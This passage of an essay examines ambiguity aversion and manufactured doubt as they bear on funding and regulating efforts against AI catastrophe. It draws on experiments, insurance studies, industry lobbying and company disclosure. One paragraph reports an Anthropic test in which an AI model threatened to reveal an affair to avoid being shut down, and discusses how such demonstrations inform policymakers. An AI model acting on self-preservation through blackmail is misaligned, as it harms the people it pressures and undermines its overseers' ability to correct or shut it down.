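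Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested all four cases with one procedure. They gave each participant €20 and asked her to pick a colour before she knew what it was for, so that nobody could rig the bets against her. She then chose between a bag with known proportions of coloured chips and a bag with unknown proportions. Of the 501 participants, 289 faced one of these four bets:

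| Bet | Attitude in earlier studies | Chose the unknown bag: everyone | Chose the unknown bag: clearly non-neutral people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | Aversion | 39% | 15% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | Seeking | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | Seeking | 58% | 71% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | Aversion | 63% | 28% |

The last column leaves out participants who were close to neutral, who made up 63% to 78% of each group. Kocher and colleagues identified them by changing the odds in the known bag until each participant switched. The other participants fit the fourfold pattern well.

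The bottom row is the most relevant to AI catastrophe. Most people in that row chose the unknown bag, the opposite of ambiguity aversion, but most of those who chose it were nearly indifferent. The evidence of aversion to ambiguity about unlikely losses comes from the remaining 25 people, who were risking €20.

"Aversion" may be the wrong word even for these people. The typical non-neutral participant treated the unknown bag's 10% chance like a known 15% chance, and its 50% chance like a known 43% chance, whether she stood to win or lose. Someone who simply disliked ambiguity would act as though winning were less likely and losing more likely, but these participants seem to have misjudged unknown probabilities in the same direction in both cases. Economists call the tendency to treat unknown probabilities as closer to fifty-fifty than they are *ambiguity-insensitivity*, and it would explain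 why people overweight unlikely events.

A donor with this tendency would behave differently from one who follows maxmin. If she treated the 10% in the budget example as 15%, she would value the catastrophe programme at 30 units instead of 20, and would fund it at k = 25. She would make the same choice whether she judged the total value of the world or the difference she made, because she has raised the probability, not the weight she puts on bad news.

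The fourfold pattern would therefore mostly favour work against catastrophe. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should be averse to ambiguity about it, and someone who sees safety research as a small chance of a huge gain should be attracted by ambiguity about that chance. But the pattern predicts that people who think a catastrophe is likely would prefer unknown odds of it to equivalent known ones. The audience at the Harvard event, for example, gave a median estimate of 70%.

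### How strong the aversion is

The largest international comparison found mild ambiguity aversion almost everywhere. In *Off the Charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. The students put a value on bets of up to €20, first with known and then with unknown probabilities. On average, ambiguity lowered the value they put on a possible gain by about 8% of the prize, or €1.70, and made a possible loss seem worse by about 3% of the amount at stake, or 70 cents.

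For losses, the effect was strongest when the loss was unlikely. By the trend that l'Haridon and colleagues fitted to the answers, ambiguity made a one-in-eight chance of losing €20 seem about €1.40 worse, which is more than half of the expected loss of €2.50. At a seven-in-eight chance, the effect had disappeared. Unlike many earlier researchers, they found little sign that people *prefer* ambiguity, either for losses or for small chances of winning. They suggest this is because students valued the known and unknown bets in separate parts of the experiment, and people react more strongly when they compare the two directly.

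Individuals differed greatly, and l'Haridon and colleagues' best model explained only 3% of the differences between them. The researchers could also explain only 19% of the variation in the same person's reactions from one bet to the next for gains, and about 10% for losses. The same approach explained roughly three-quarters of this variation when the students knew the probabilities. Much of what an experiment records as a person's attitude to ambiguity may therefore be noise.

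Stricter tests find even less aversion. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve repeated Ellsberg's three-colour problem with cards at Harvard and University College London. They varied the number of red cards to find where each person became indifferent between a known and an unknown bet, and counted someone as averse only if she avoided ambiguity in both of Ellsberg's choices. About a third of the results fit people who treated the two unknown colours as equally likely, and no other theory fit nearly as well. Maxmin, applied to every possible mix of cards, fit very badly.

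Binmore and colleagues could explain the remaining results by assuming that people start out neutral and sometimes stray. In the best-fitting version, people strayed towards aversion 20% of the time and towards ambiguity-seeking 10% of the time. Binmore and colleagues think these figures may be low partly because they had taken care to show participants that nobody was manipulating the cards. The way of counting also mattered, since in one version 73% of the results would have looked strongly averse if the researchers had considered only the first of Ellsberg's choices. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let people choose which events to bet on and likewise found that a large majority were neutral and few were averse.

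These experiments all involved gains, so they can't show how people feel about unlikely losses. But they do weaken the assumption that ambiguity aversion is nearly universal and that researchers can simply extend it from urn experiments to AI.

It is also unclear whether people's attitudes in a laboratory predict what they do elsewhere. Trautmann and van de Kuilen describe the evidence as limited and mixed. In *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, ambiguity aversion was only weakly related to share ownership, while more ambiguity-insensitive people were less likely to own shares or a private business. l'Haridon and colleagues mention a large field experiment in India in which measured ambiguity aversion did not correlate with buying insurance.

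### Very small probabilities and large sums

A 10% chance of losing €20 is very unlike a catastrophe, so some researchers have tested larger losses at lower probabilities. In *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes*, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) gave some of their 99 students €300 that they might lose, and offered others the chance to win the same amount. The outcome depended on a ticket drawn from a bag. Each ticket had a number from 1 to 200, but the students didn't know how many tickets there were or which numbers were on them. They bet on between one and six numbers they chose themselves. If every number was equally likely, the chance that the ticket matched one of their numbers was between 0.5% and 3%.

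Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu checked whether each student's answers were consistent with one another, without assuming what chance the student gave each number. A student who treats two numbers as each having a 1% chance should treat the pair as having a 2% chance. About a third of the students came close to this. The rest gave rare events more weight separately than together, and did so more strongly for losses than for gains.

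Someone like this could lose money to an insurer. Suppose she treats each of two dangers as having a 2% chance when she considers it alone, but treats the two together as having a 3% chance. With €300 at stake, she would pay €6 to insure against each danger separately, or €12 in total, but only €9 for a single policy covering both. A fundraiser might also collect more by describing an AI-designed pandemic, a cyberattack and a loss of control as three separate dangers than by asking for money to prevent "AI catastrophe".

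The insurance survey by Gandhi and colleagues had more than 4,000 respondents and involved much smaller sums. Respondents imagined owning a machine worth 100 virtual dollars (five real dollars) that might be damaged, and stated the most they would pay to insure it. They answered for five known probabilities of damage, including 10%, and for five ranges, which for one group included the 1% to 19% range from the budget example. Uncertainty about the probability could add as much as 100% of the expected loss to what people would pay, and the effect was largest for unlikely losses.

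This is a strong reaction. A person who followed maxmin would add 9 virtual dollars to an expected loss of 10 when the range was 1% to 19%. But half of the respondents were also told that every figure in the range was equally likely, which made the overall probability an unambiguous 10%. They reacted much like the others, so these respondents may have disliked complicated probabilities more than unknown ones.

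*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) reports an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. Many participants refused to pay anything for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people refused and the rest offered more, which looks like ambiguity aversion. But making the ambiguous probability a thousand times as high had almost no effect on what people would pay. The amount depended much more on how worried they felt than on how probable they thought the loss was.

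Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu object that the experiment did not separate people's attitudes to ambiguity from their attitudes to risk, or control for their beliefs about the probabilities, which is a good reason not to use it as a measure of ambiguity aversion. The lack of response to a thousandfold change is still hard to reconcile with sensible budgeting under any of the rules. In the budget example, raising the probability of catastrophe from 0.01% to 10% raises the value of the catastrophe programme from 0.02 units to 20. A public that would pay the same in both cases might support a large safety budget or none at all, and neither would be strong evidence of how likely people think a catastrophe is.

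### Climate negotiators in Paris

For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 people from 49 countries at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. They use "policymaker" broadly. Of the 80, 43 were negotiators, including three heads of delegation, and most of the others represented campaign groups or worked in research.

Each person could bet on red or black for a prize of €50, and one in every 50 would play for real money. One urn contained 50 red and 50 black balls. Berger and Bosetti compared it with three others:

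| Alternative urn | Preferred the known urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss decides whether all the balls are red or all are black | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| One expert thinks all the balls are red, another thinks all are black | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| 100 balls in an unknown mix | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |

The coin-toss urn offers an even chance of winning, but seeing this takes a little arithmetic. Of the 46 people who avoided the unknown mix, 22 were indifferent between the coin-toss urn and the known one, so an inability to combine two simple probabilities can't explain why those 22 disliked the unknown mix. Most of the 46 also avoided the urn with the contradictory experts. Berger and Bosetti conclude that policymakers' ambiguity aversion is not necessarily irrational and may be a real preference about unknown probabilities.

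The result may apply to AI, where officials also hear from experts who contradict each other. However, the policymakers were betting on an even chance of a prize, where nearly all researchers find ambiguity aversion. The policymakers might react quite differently to an unlikely catastrophe. They were also less averse than the 189 Italian university students who answered the same questions, 70% of whom preferred the known urn to the unknown mix.

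### Insurers and AI liability

Insurers are averse to ambiguity even though they deal with unlikely losses for a living. In the experiment reported in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), American insurers set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires. They charged more when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when they knew it.

The insurers' prices also depended on the kind of ambiguity. In some cases the experts agreed on a range, and in others each group gave a precise figure but the figures differed. For floods and hurricanes, the insurers tended to charge more when the experts' figures differed, whereas for fires they charged more when the experts agreed on a range. AI catastrophe seems closer to the hurricane case, since it would affect many people at once and forecasters' figures conflict. A single published range, such as 1% to 19%, doesn't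 show whether forecasters agreed on that range or gave different figures within it.

An insurer that excludes AI from its ordinary liability policies may be responding to ambiguity, but it also has reason to avoid losses that may all come at once, even if their probability is known. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a known 1% chance of a $1 million claim, so that it expects to pay $10 million. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely exceed $20 million, but if a single event would trigger all of them, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

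1. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will very rarely pay more than $20 million.
2. If every customer relies on the same AI model, and one fault in it would cause all of the claims, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million on average. But it now has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

The second insurer may refuse to sell the policies even though it knows every probability. Ambiguity about the frequency of claims has a similar but milder effect. If the chance of a claim is equally likely to be 0% or 2% for all customers, the insurer will pay either nothing or about $20 million, and selling more policies doesn't average this out. The two explanations therefore overlap, because not knowing a probability that all customers share makes their losses correlated.

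Ambiguity aversion and fear of simultaneous losses still predict somewhat different behaviour. An insurer worried mainly about ambiguity should charge extra even for a single small policy, and should lower its price as claims data accumulate. One worried mainly about simultaneous losses should limit its total AI liability, even with good data. A blanket exclusion fits the second worry better, since the insurers in the experiment responded to ambiguity by raising prices. But they also charged extra when the probability of a house fire was ambiguous, and house fires seldom ruin an insurer, so fear of simultaneous losses can't fully explain how insurers respond to unknown probabilities.

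### Public concern about present and future harms

Protection against an AI catastrophe would benefit everyone, so people might leave others to pay for it. Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues, in *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, studied a similar problem using a game in which a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total, and nobody is sure how much is enough. In theory, players who followed maxmin, judging each choice by the least favorable probabilities, would contribute more when the probabilities were ambiguous. But in a representative sample of 1,500 Spaniards, ambiguity had no effect on average contributions.

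Critics of the focus on AI catastrophe fear that frightening stories distract the public from harms that are already happening. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. According to AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a summary from April 2025, the catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses.

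This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of concern and catastrophe uses it up. It bears less on the argument about money and official attention, because a grant-maker can't spend the same dollar on two problems, even if people can worry about both at once. Years of lobbying are also a much stronger influence than a few headlines. The greater worry about present harms doesn't show ambiguity aversion either, since people may think those harms are more likely to affect them.

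When people have to divide money among possible catastrophes, they tend to spread it too evenly. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent threats to humanity. Participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. They had to maximise humanity's chance of surviving all three. The experiments had 2,072 participants in total.

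The best way to divide money among threats is not obvious, because the chances of surviving each one multiply. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9% gives an overall chance of 9% × 40% = 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% gives 4% × 80% = 3.2%. The 5-point increase therefore helps more than the 40-point increase. Participants sensibly gave more money to threats that money could reduce, but too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive.

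This mistake would matter less at the probabilities most forecasters give for AI catastrophe, because survival chances of 81% and 99%, the two ends of the range in the budget example, differ by a factor of only about 1.2. The habit of spreading money evenly is more relevant. Elga and colleagues' participants showed it even though they knew all the probabilities and so had no ambiguity to hedge against. An official who splits a budget equally between known harms and catastrophe may be acting on the same habit, even if the split looks like the minimax-regret rule or a cautious response to ambiguity.

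### What people do and what they should do

None of these experiments can establish whether a donor *ought* to dislike ambiguity. A donor persuaded by Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms needn't abandon maxmin just because only two of the 82 students in the York experiment bid as it requires. Al-Najjar and Weinstein could still be right that ambiguity aversion is a mistake, even though most of the negotiators in Paris showed it.

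If a government should defer to its citizens' attitudes to ambiguity, the evidence suggests that those attitudes would not consistently favour either side. Most people in Kocher and colleagues' experiment were close to neutral, so a government that followed the majority would roughly maximise expected value. If it gave more weight to people with strong feelings, it would face the problem that those feelings change with the description of the bet. The same safety programme can be described as a way to avoid an unlikely loss or as a small chance of a large gain, and people tend to dislike ambiguity in the first case and like it in the second.

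Officials would also have to decide which reactions to defer to. The negotiators who handled the coin toss correctly and still avoided the unknown urn may have had a considered preference, like the respondents who stood by their choices after Ellsberg explained the contradiction. It is harder to defend paying more for two separate policies than for one that covers the same dangers, or offering the same amount when a disaster becomes a thousand times as likely. A government that copied those reactions would be repeating errors that many citizens would probably want to correct if somebody pointed them out.

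## Whether the uncertainty has been manufactured

A donor's set of priors depends partly on what other people tell her, and some of those people gain or lose money depending on what she decides. Forecasters with no stake in AI companies disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, so the ambiguity would exist even if nobody manufactured it. But an interested party can widen the range of probabilities she considers or keep it from narrowing, and under some decision rules a single extra prior can change what she funds.

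### Tobacco and climate

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway reconstructed the best-known case in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), using documents that emerged in lawsuits in the 1990s. In 1953 researchers found that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and set up a research committee, which mainly found, funded and promoted studies that contradicted the growing consensus about smoking. In 1954 the committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

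Oreskes and Conway found similar campaigns over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1990, for example, the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), the epidemiologist David Michaels described the same tactics among makers of dangerous chemicals.

It is hard to say how much the tobacco industry's propaganda achieved, because smoking was part of the culture, even among doctors and legislators, and the industry also gave politicians a lot of money. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner therefore built a model in which they could add or remove the propaganda while keeping everything else the same.

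### How an interested party shifts beliefs

In the model, treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but at first nobody knows this.

1. Each scientist tries the treatment she currently thinks is better, shares the results with colleagues, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.
2. Policymakers do no experiments. They start out doubtful about B and update on the results of the scientists they listen to.
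3. A propagandist watches all the scientists and passes on to the policymakers only the results that happen to favour A.

In many simulations of this version, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite, even though nobody faked or suppressed a study.

Suppose 50 scientists each try B on ten patients. B works 60% of the time, but a policymaker doesn't know whether its success rate is 60% or 40%. A typical study, with six successes, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 2.25, and a study with four successes divides them by 2.25. By chance, about eight of the 50 studies will have four successes or fewer. Suppose the policymaker starts at even odds, then hears about one typical study from a scientist and those eight from the propagandist. She will think there is less than a 1% chance that B is the better treatment. If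 she had seen all 50 studies, she would have been practically certain that it is.

Weatherall and colleagues found that this selective sharing is often more effective than funding research and publishing only the favourable results. Journalists who give both sides to be fair can unintentionally have the same effect. Policymakers are harder to deceive if they listen to more scientists. They would also be harder to deceive if they distrusted the propagandist, but in the model they take every result at face value.

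*Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018) studies a government that wants to do what citizens think is best for them. An industry can pay for reports that its activity is harmless, and the citizens don't know that it is misleading them. In an earlier version (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015), citizens give the industry's information as much credence as the scientists'. In the budget example, suppose scientists put the probability of catastrophe, p, at 19%, industry reports put it at 1%, and citizens settle on 10%. A government that follows the citizens values the catastrophe programme at 20 units and funds known harms at k = 25, although the catastrophe programme is worth 38 at the scientists' figure.

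Such a government may support research because the research helps firms falsely reassure citizens. Bramoullé and Orset found that an independent research agency limits the harm.

An industry can also attack the people who warn of a harm. The economists Mireille Chiroleu-Assouline and Thomas Lyon, in a paper also called *Merchants of Doubt*, modelled a firm that suggests a campaign group may be too extreme to believe, or sets up a think tank to give its own scientific testimony. They found, surprisingly, that the firm prefers a think tank that sometimes takes radical positions nobody finds credible to one that is moderate and credible.

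### Which doubts work on which donor

These models describe people misled by a belief or a message. A decision-maker who uses maxmin can be easier to influence than those people, because she only has to be convinced that an extreme probability is reasonable enough to include in her set, not that it is correct.

In the budget example, p ranges from 1% to 19% and the catastrophe programme removes a share f = 2% of the danger. The table gives the programme's value after somebody persuades the donor to consider one more possibility. In the last column, she uses the smooth model with λ = 0.001, starts with equal weights on 1% and 19%, and gives the new possibility a weight of only 1%.

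| New possibility | Maxmin over total value | Maxmin over the difference made | Smooth model over total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 2 | 32.8 |
| p is 0.1% | 38 | 0.2 | 32.7 |
| p is 50% | 100 | 2 | 51.0 |
| f is 0 | 0 | 0 | 32.5 |

A company that wants to prevent spending on AI safety gains nothing by telling a donor who follows maxmin over total value that the danger may be tiny. Spreading doubt about the remedy would work much better, as it does with vaccines. A campaigner who wants her money would do well to tell her about a forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50%. That forecast would not affect a donor who applied maxmin to the difference she made, because she would consider only the lowest probability estimate.

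The smooth model protects the donor well against the two reassuring doubts but less well against the alarming one. Giving a weight of only 1% to a probability of 50% raises the programme's value by more than half, because this donor's aversion to ambiguity makes very bad prospects count heavily. The increase would be smaller if her aversion were milder.

A regulator who acts only on proven harm is roughly like the donor who looks at the lowest figure. This regulator will treat the harm as unproven as long as one reassuring estimate remains respectable. The tobacco companies could therefore hold off such a regulator by keeping the question from looking settled, without having to show that cigarettes were safe.

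People can manufacture doubt about known harms too. If somebody persuaded a maxmin donor that the known-harms programme might achieve nothing, its value to her would fall from 15 units to 0. Documented harms are harder to cast doubt on only where outsiders can repeat the measurement, as they can with tenant-screening software.

### The charge that companies demand proof to delay regulation

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent demands for evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil-fuel campaigns. When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom also appealed to empirical evidence when he later vetoed the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen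 Horowitz, wrote that governments should create new rules only once they understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, argued similarly about present harms, denying that there was massive evidence of AI discrimination.

Casper and colleagues present unlabelled quotations from Lofgren's letter, from Singer and from a cancer doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, and invite readers to guess which is which. The striking resemblance does little to show bad faith, because someone who honestly thinks the evidence is poor would use much the same words. The tobacco companies' statements were dishonest because their own research contradicted them.

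The better evidence is about undisclosed interests. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) argued that policies involving a large commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI businesses. A note was later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The omission is documented, but it is an inference that those interests shaped the argument. The article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, which a company trying to hide dangers would be unlikely to want, although it did not specify what regulators should do about either. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance,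 distrust the forecasts for reasons that don't depend on who pays for AI research.

Companies have certainly spent a lot on influence:

- More than 3,500 lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*.
- In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.
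- Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, as reported by Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.
- AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the November elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

But much of the election money went to opposing sides. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two networks. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single national set of rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the two groups' positions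 are closer than this suggests, since both accept some regulation. Donations to candidates also don't show that anybody is spreading doubt about the probability of catastrophe, because a company can oppose fifty different state laws without having any opinion about extinction.

Their fight over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, is more revealing. Before signing the act, the governor persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future supported the weaker law but spent about $8 million against Bores's campaign for Congress, largely because he had pushed for the stronger one. Public First spent about $15 million on his side. Bores lost, though to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety. It is awkward to ask for evidence of harm while opposing a law that would make companies report some of it.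 Still, Leading the Future said it objected to inconsistent rules across states, and no public evidence shows that its donors wanted to hide dangers.

The AI industry resembles the tobacco industry in how it uses money and in some of its arguments. But there is no known equivalent of the tobacco companies' internal files, and leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that AI might cause extinction.

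### The charge that companies and advocates exaggerate the catastrophe

That statement is part of the evidence for the opposite charge. AlgorithmWatch and others suspect that talk of extinction makes companies look responsible and draws attention away from present harms. A second version of the charge is about market power. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the biggest companies don't need to capture AI regulation because they created it. Techdirt quotes a news report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions, which might cement the two companies' lead.

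The companies have supported some regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). But Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's gifts on elections. Neither that restriction nor its rivals' fears settle the company's motive, because a company may profit from rules against a danger it sincerely believes in. Anyone who claims there is a coordinated plan also has to explain why OpenAI argued for tighter restrictions while its president funded the campaign for lighter ones.

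There is better evidence that researchers choose results for their effect on an audience. In an Anthropic experiment, an AI model in a fictional office threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told a journalist that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

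This is not an admission of exaggeration, since the model did behave that way in the test, and a memorable demonstration can be an honest way to explain an unfamiliar danger. But such a demonstration has something in common with selective sharing in Weatherall and colleagues' model, where every result is genuine but the choice of results misleads policymakers. A policymaker who hears about the blackmail also needs to know how contrived the situation was and how models behaved in less dramatic tests.

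The evidence is weaker for the charge that warnings about catastrophe divert attention from present harms. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read headlines about catastrophe still worried more about present harms. And many people who warn about extinction, such as Hinton and Bengio, don't run companies that would benefit from regulation. They may still be wrong about the probability of catastrophe, but their motives give no reason to think so.

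### Evidence that outsiders can't see

A company can also affect the range of reasonable priors by keeping evidence to itself. The clearest recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

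METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

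The stated reason is plausible, because publishing details of how to speed up AI research could help other companies do the same and so increase the danger the assessment was meant to measure. But a company protecting its trade secrets would make the same redactions, so outsiders can't infer the motive from them. They also can't safely assume that the withheld evidence is alarming, because evidence useful to competitors could make the risk look higher or lower. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

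In another case, the difference between the public and private evidence was small but important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR the private report, so its conduct was very different from that of the tobacco companies, but the case fits badly with the idea that Anthropic always exaggerates.

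Such gaps between public and private evidence aren't limited to one company or one year. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final version of OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the public had to take the company's word for them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on an internal survey that provided little evidence about overall risk.

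Secrecy can stop a donor from removing a prior from her set, though it doesn't add one. Suppose people inside a company could rule out any p below 5%. If they published the evidence, a donor who applied maxmin to the difference she made would value the catastrophe programme at 10 units instead of 2. A donor who applied maxmin to total value would value the programme at 38 either way, so she would lose nothing by the secrecy. But she would lose a great deal if the company hid evidence that a doubtful safety method worked.

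### Disclosure and independent access

Casper and colleagues propose to break the deadlock over evidence by distinguishing rules about *what* developers may do with AI, such as a ban on some use, from rules about *how* they do it, such as a duty to report accidents. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt reporting duties sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess them, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. As of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Canada and Britain had adopted only one, a government AI institute.

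Without a duty to keep records, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help the other side in a lawsuit. They reply to the complaint about cost that leading developers have already promised risk assessments, which are among the most demanding items on the list. Another objection is that the information might lead to stricter regulation later, but it would do so only if it persuaded people.

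The budget example suggests what such information could be worth. Suppose p is known to be 10%, the catastrophe programme removes either 4% of the danger or none of it, and the known-harms programme does 15 units of good. A report that revealed how much danger the catastrophe programme removes would let the donor fund that programme if it does 40 units of good, and the known-harms programme if it does none. Without the report, she might fund the one that does less good. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the report is worth 7.5 units to a donor who maximises expected value. It is worth 6.25 units to a donor who puts a weight of 0.75 on the worst case, but nothing to one who uses maxmin, as was true of the test that revealed p. A government that wants to be cautious about AI therefore shouldn't use maxmin to decide how much evidence to collect.

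*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evidence should include simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harms. If only observed harms count, a demand for evidence excludes every danger that hasn't happened yet. But companies run many of these tests themselves, so outsiders need access to the failures as well as the successes. A company required to publish only some results could choose which ones to share.

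Independent assessors with access to confidential data could partly solve this problem, since they can report a conclusion without publishing trade secrets. But readers have to trust the assessor, and the assessor needs the company's cooperation. Casper and colleagues propose that companies give the public a redacted version of their documents and the authorities an unredacted one. This would also test Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions, which supports withholding information from competitors but not from a government that can keep it secret. Bramoullé and Orset's result implies, however, that the people who read the documents should be independent of both politicians and companies.

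### Which priors count, and who has to prove what

A donor could protect herself by deciding in advance which estimates to admit to her set. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would be too strict, because employees of AI companies have seen evidence that nobody else has. She could instead require forecasters to disclose their interests and give their reasons. She could also drop the two highest and two lowest of 20 forecasts, so that a single planted figure would make little difference. But an organised group could supply three extreme forecasts as easily as one, and the rule would also discard an honest forecast that was extreme but correct. Any rule should apply equally to low and high estimates, and to claims about both remedies and dangers. A donor who demands a mechanism and data before she admits p = 50%, but accepts f = 0 on someone's word, has already decided against the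 catastrophe programme.

The burden of proof raises the same problem for governments. If regulators have to prove harm, companies gain by prolonging doubt. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". If developers have to prove safety instead, as Druzin and colleagues propose, the developers' opponents and competitors gain by inventing dangers that nobody can rule out. A burden of proof that varies with the regulation is harder to exploit. A government could require reports and outside tests based on a plausible concern, but require much better evidence for a ban, showing both that the danger is real and that the ban would reduce it. Companies would then find it harder to benefit from ignorance, because claiming that nobody knows enough would strengthen the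 case for outside tests.
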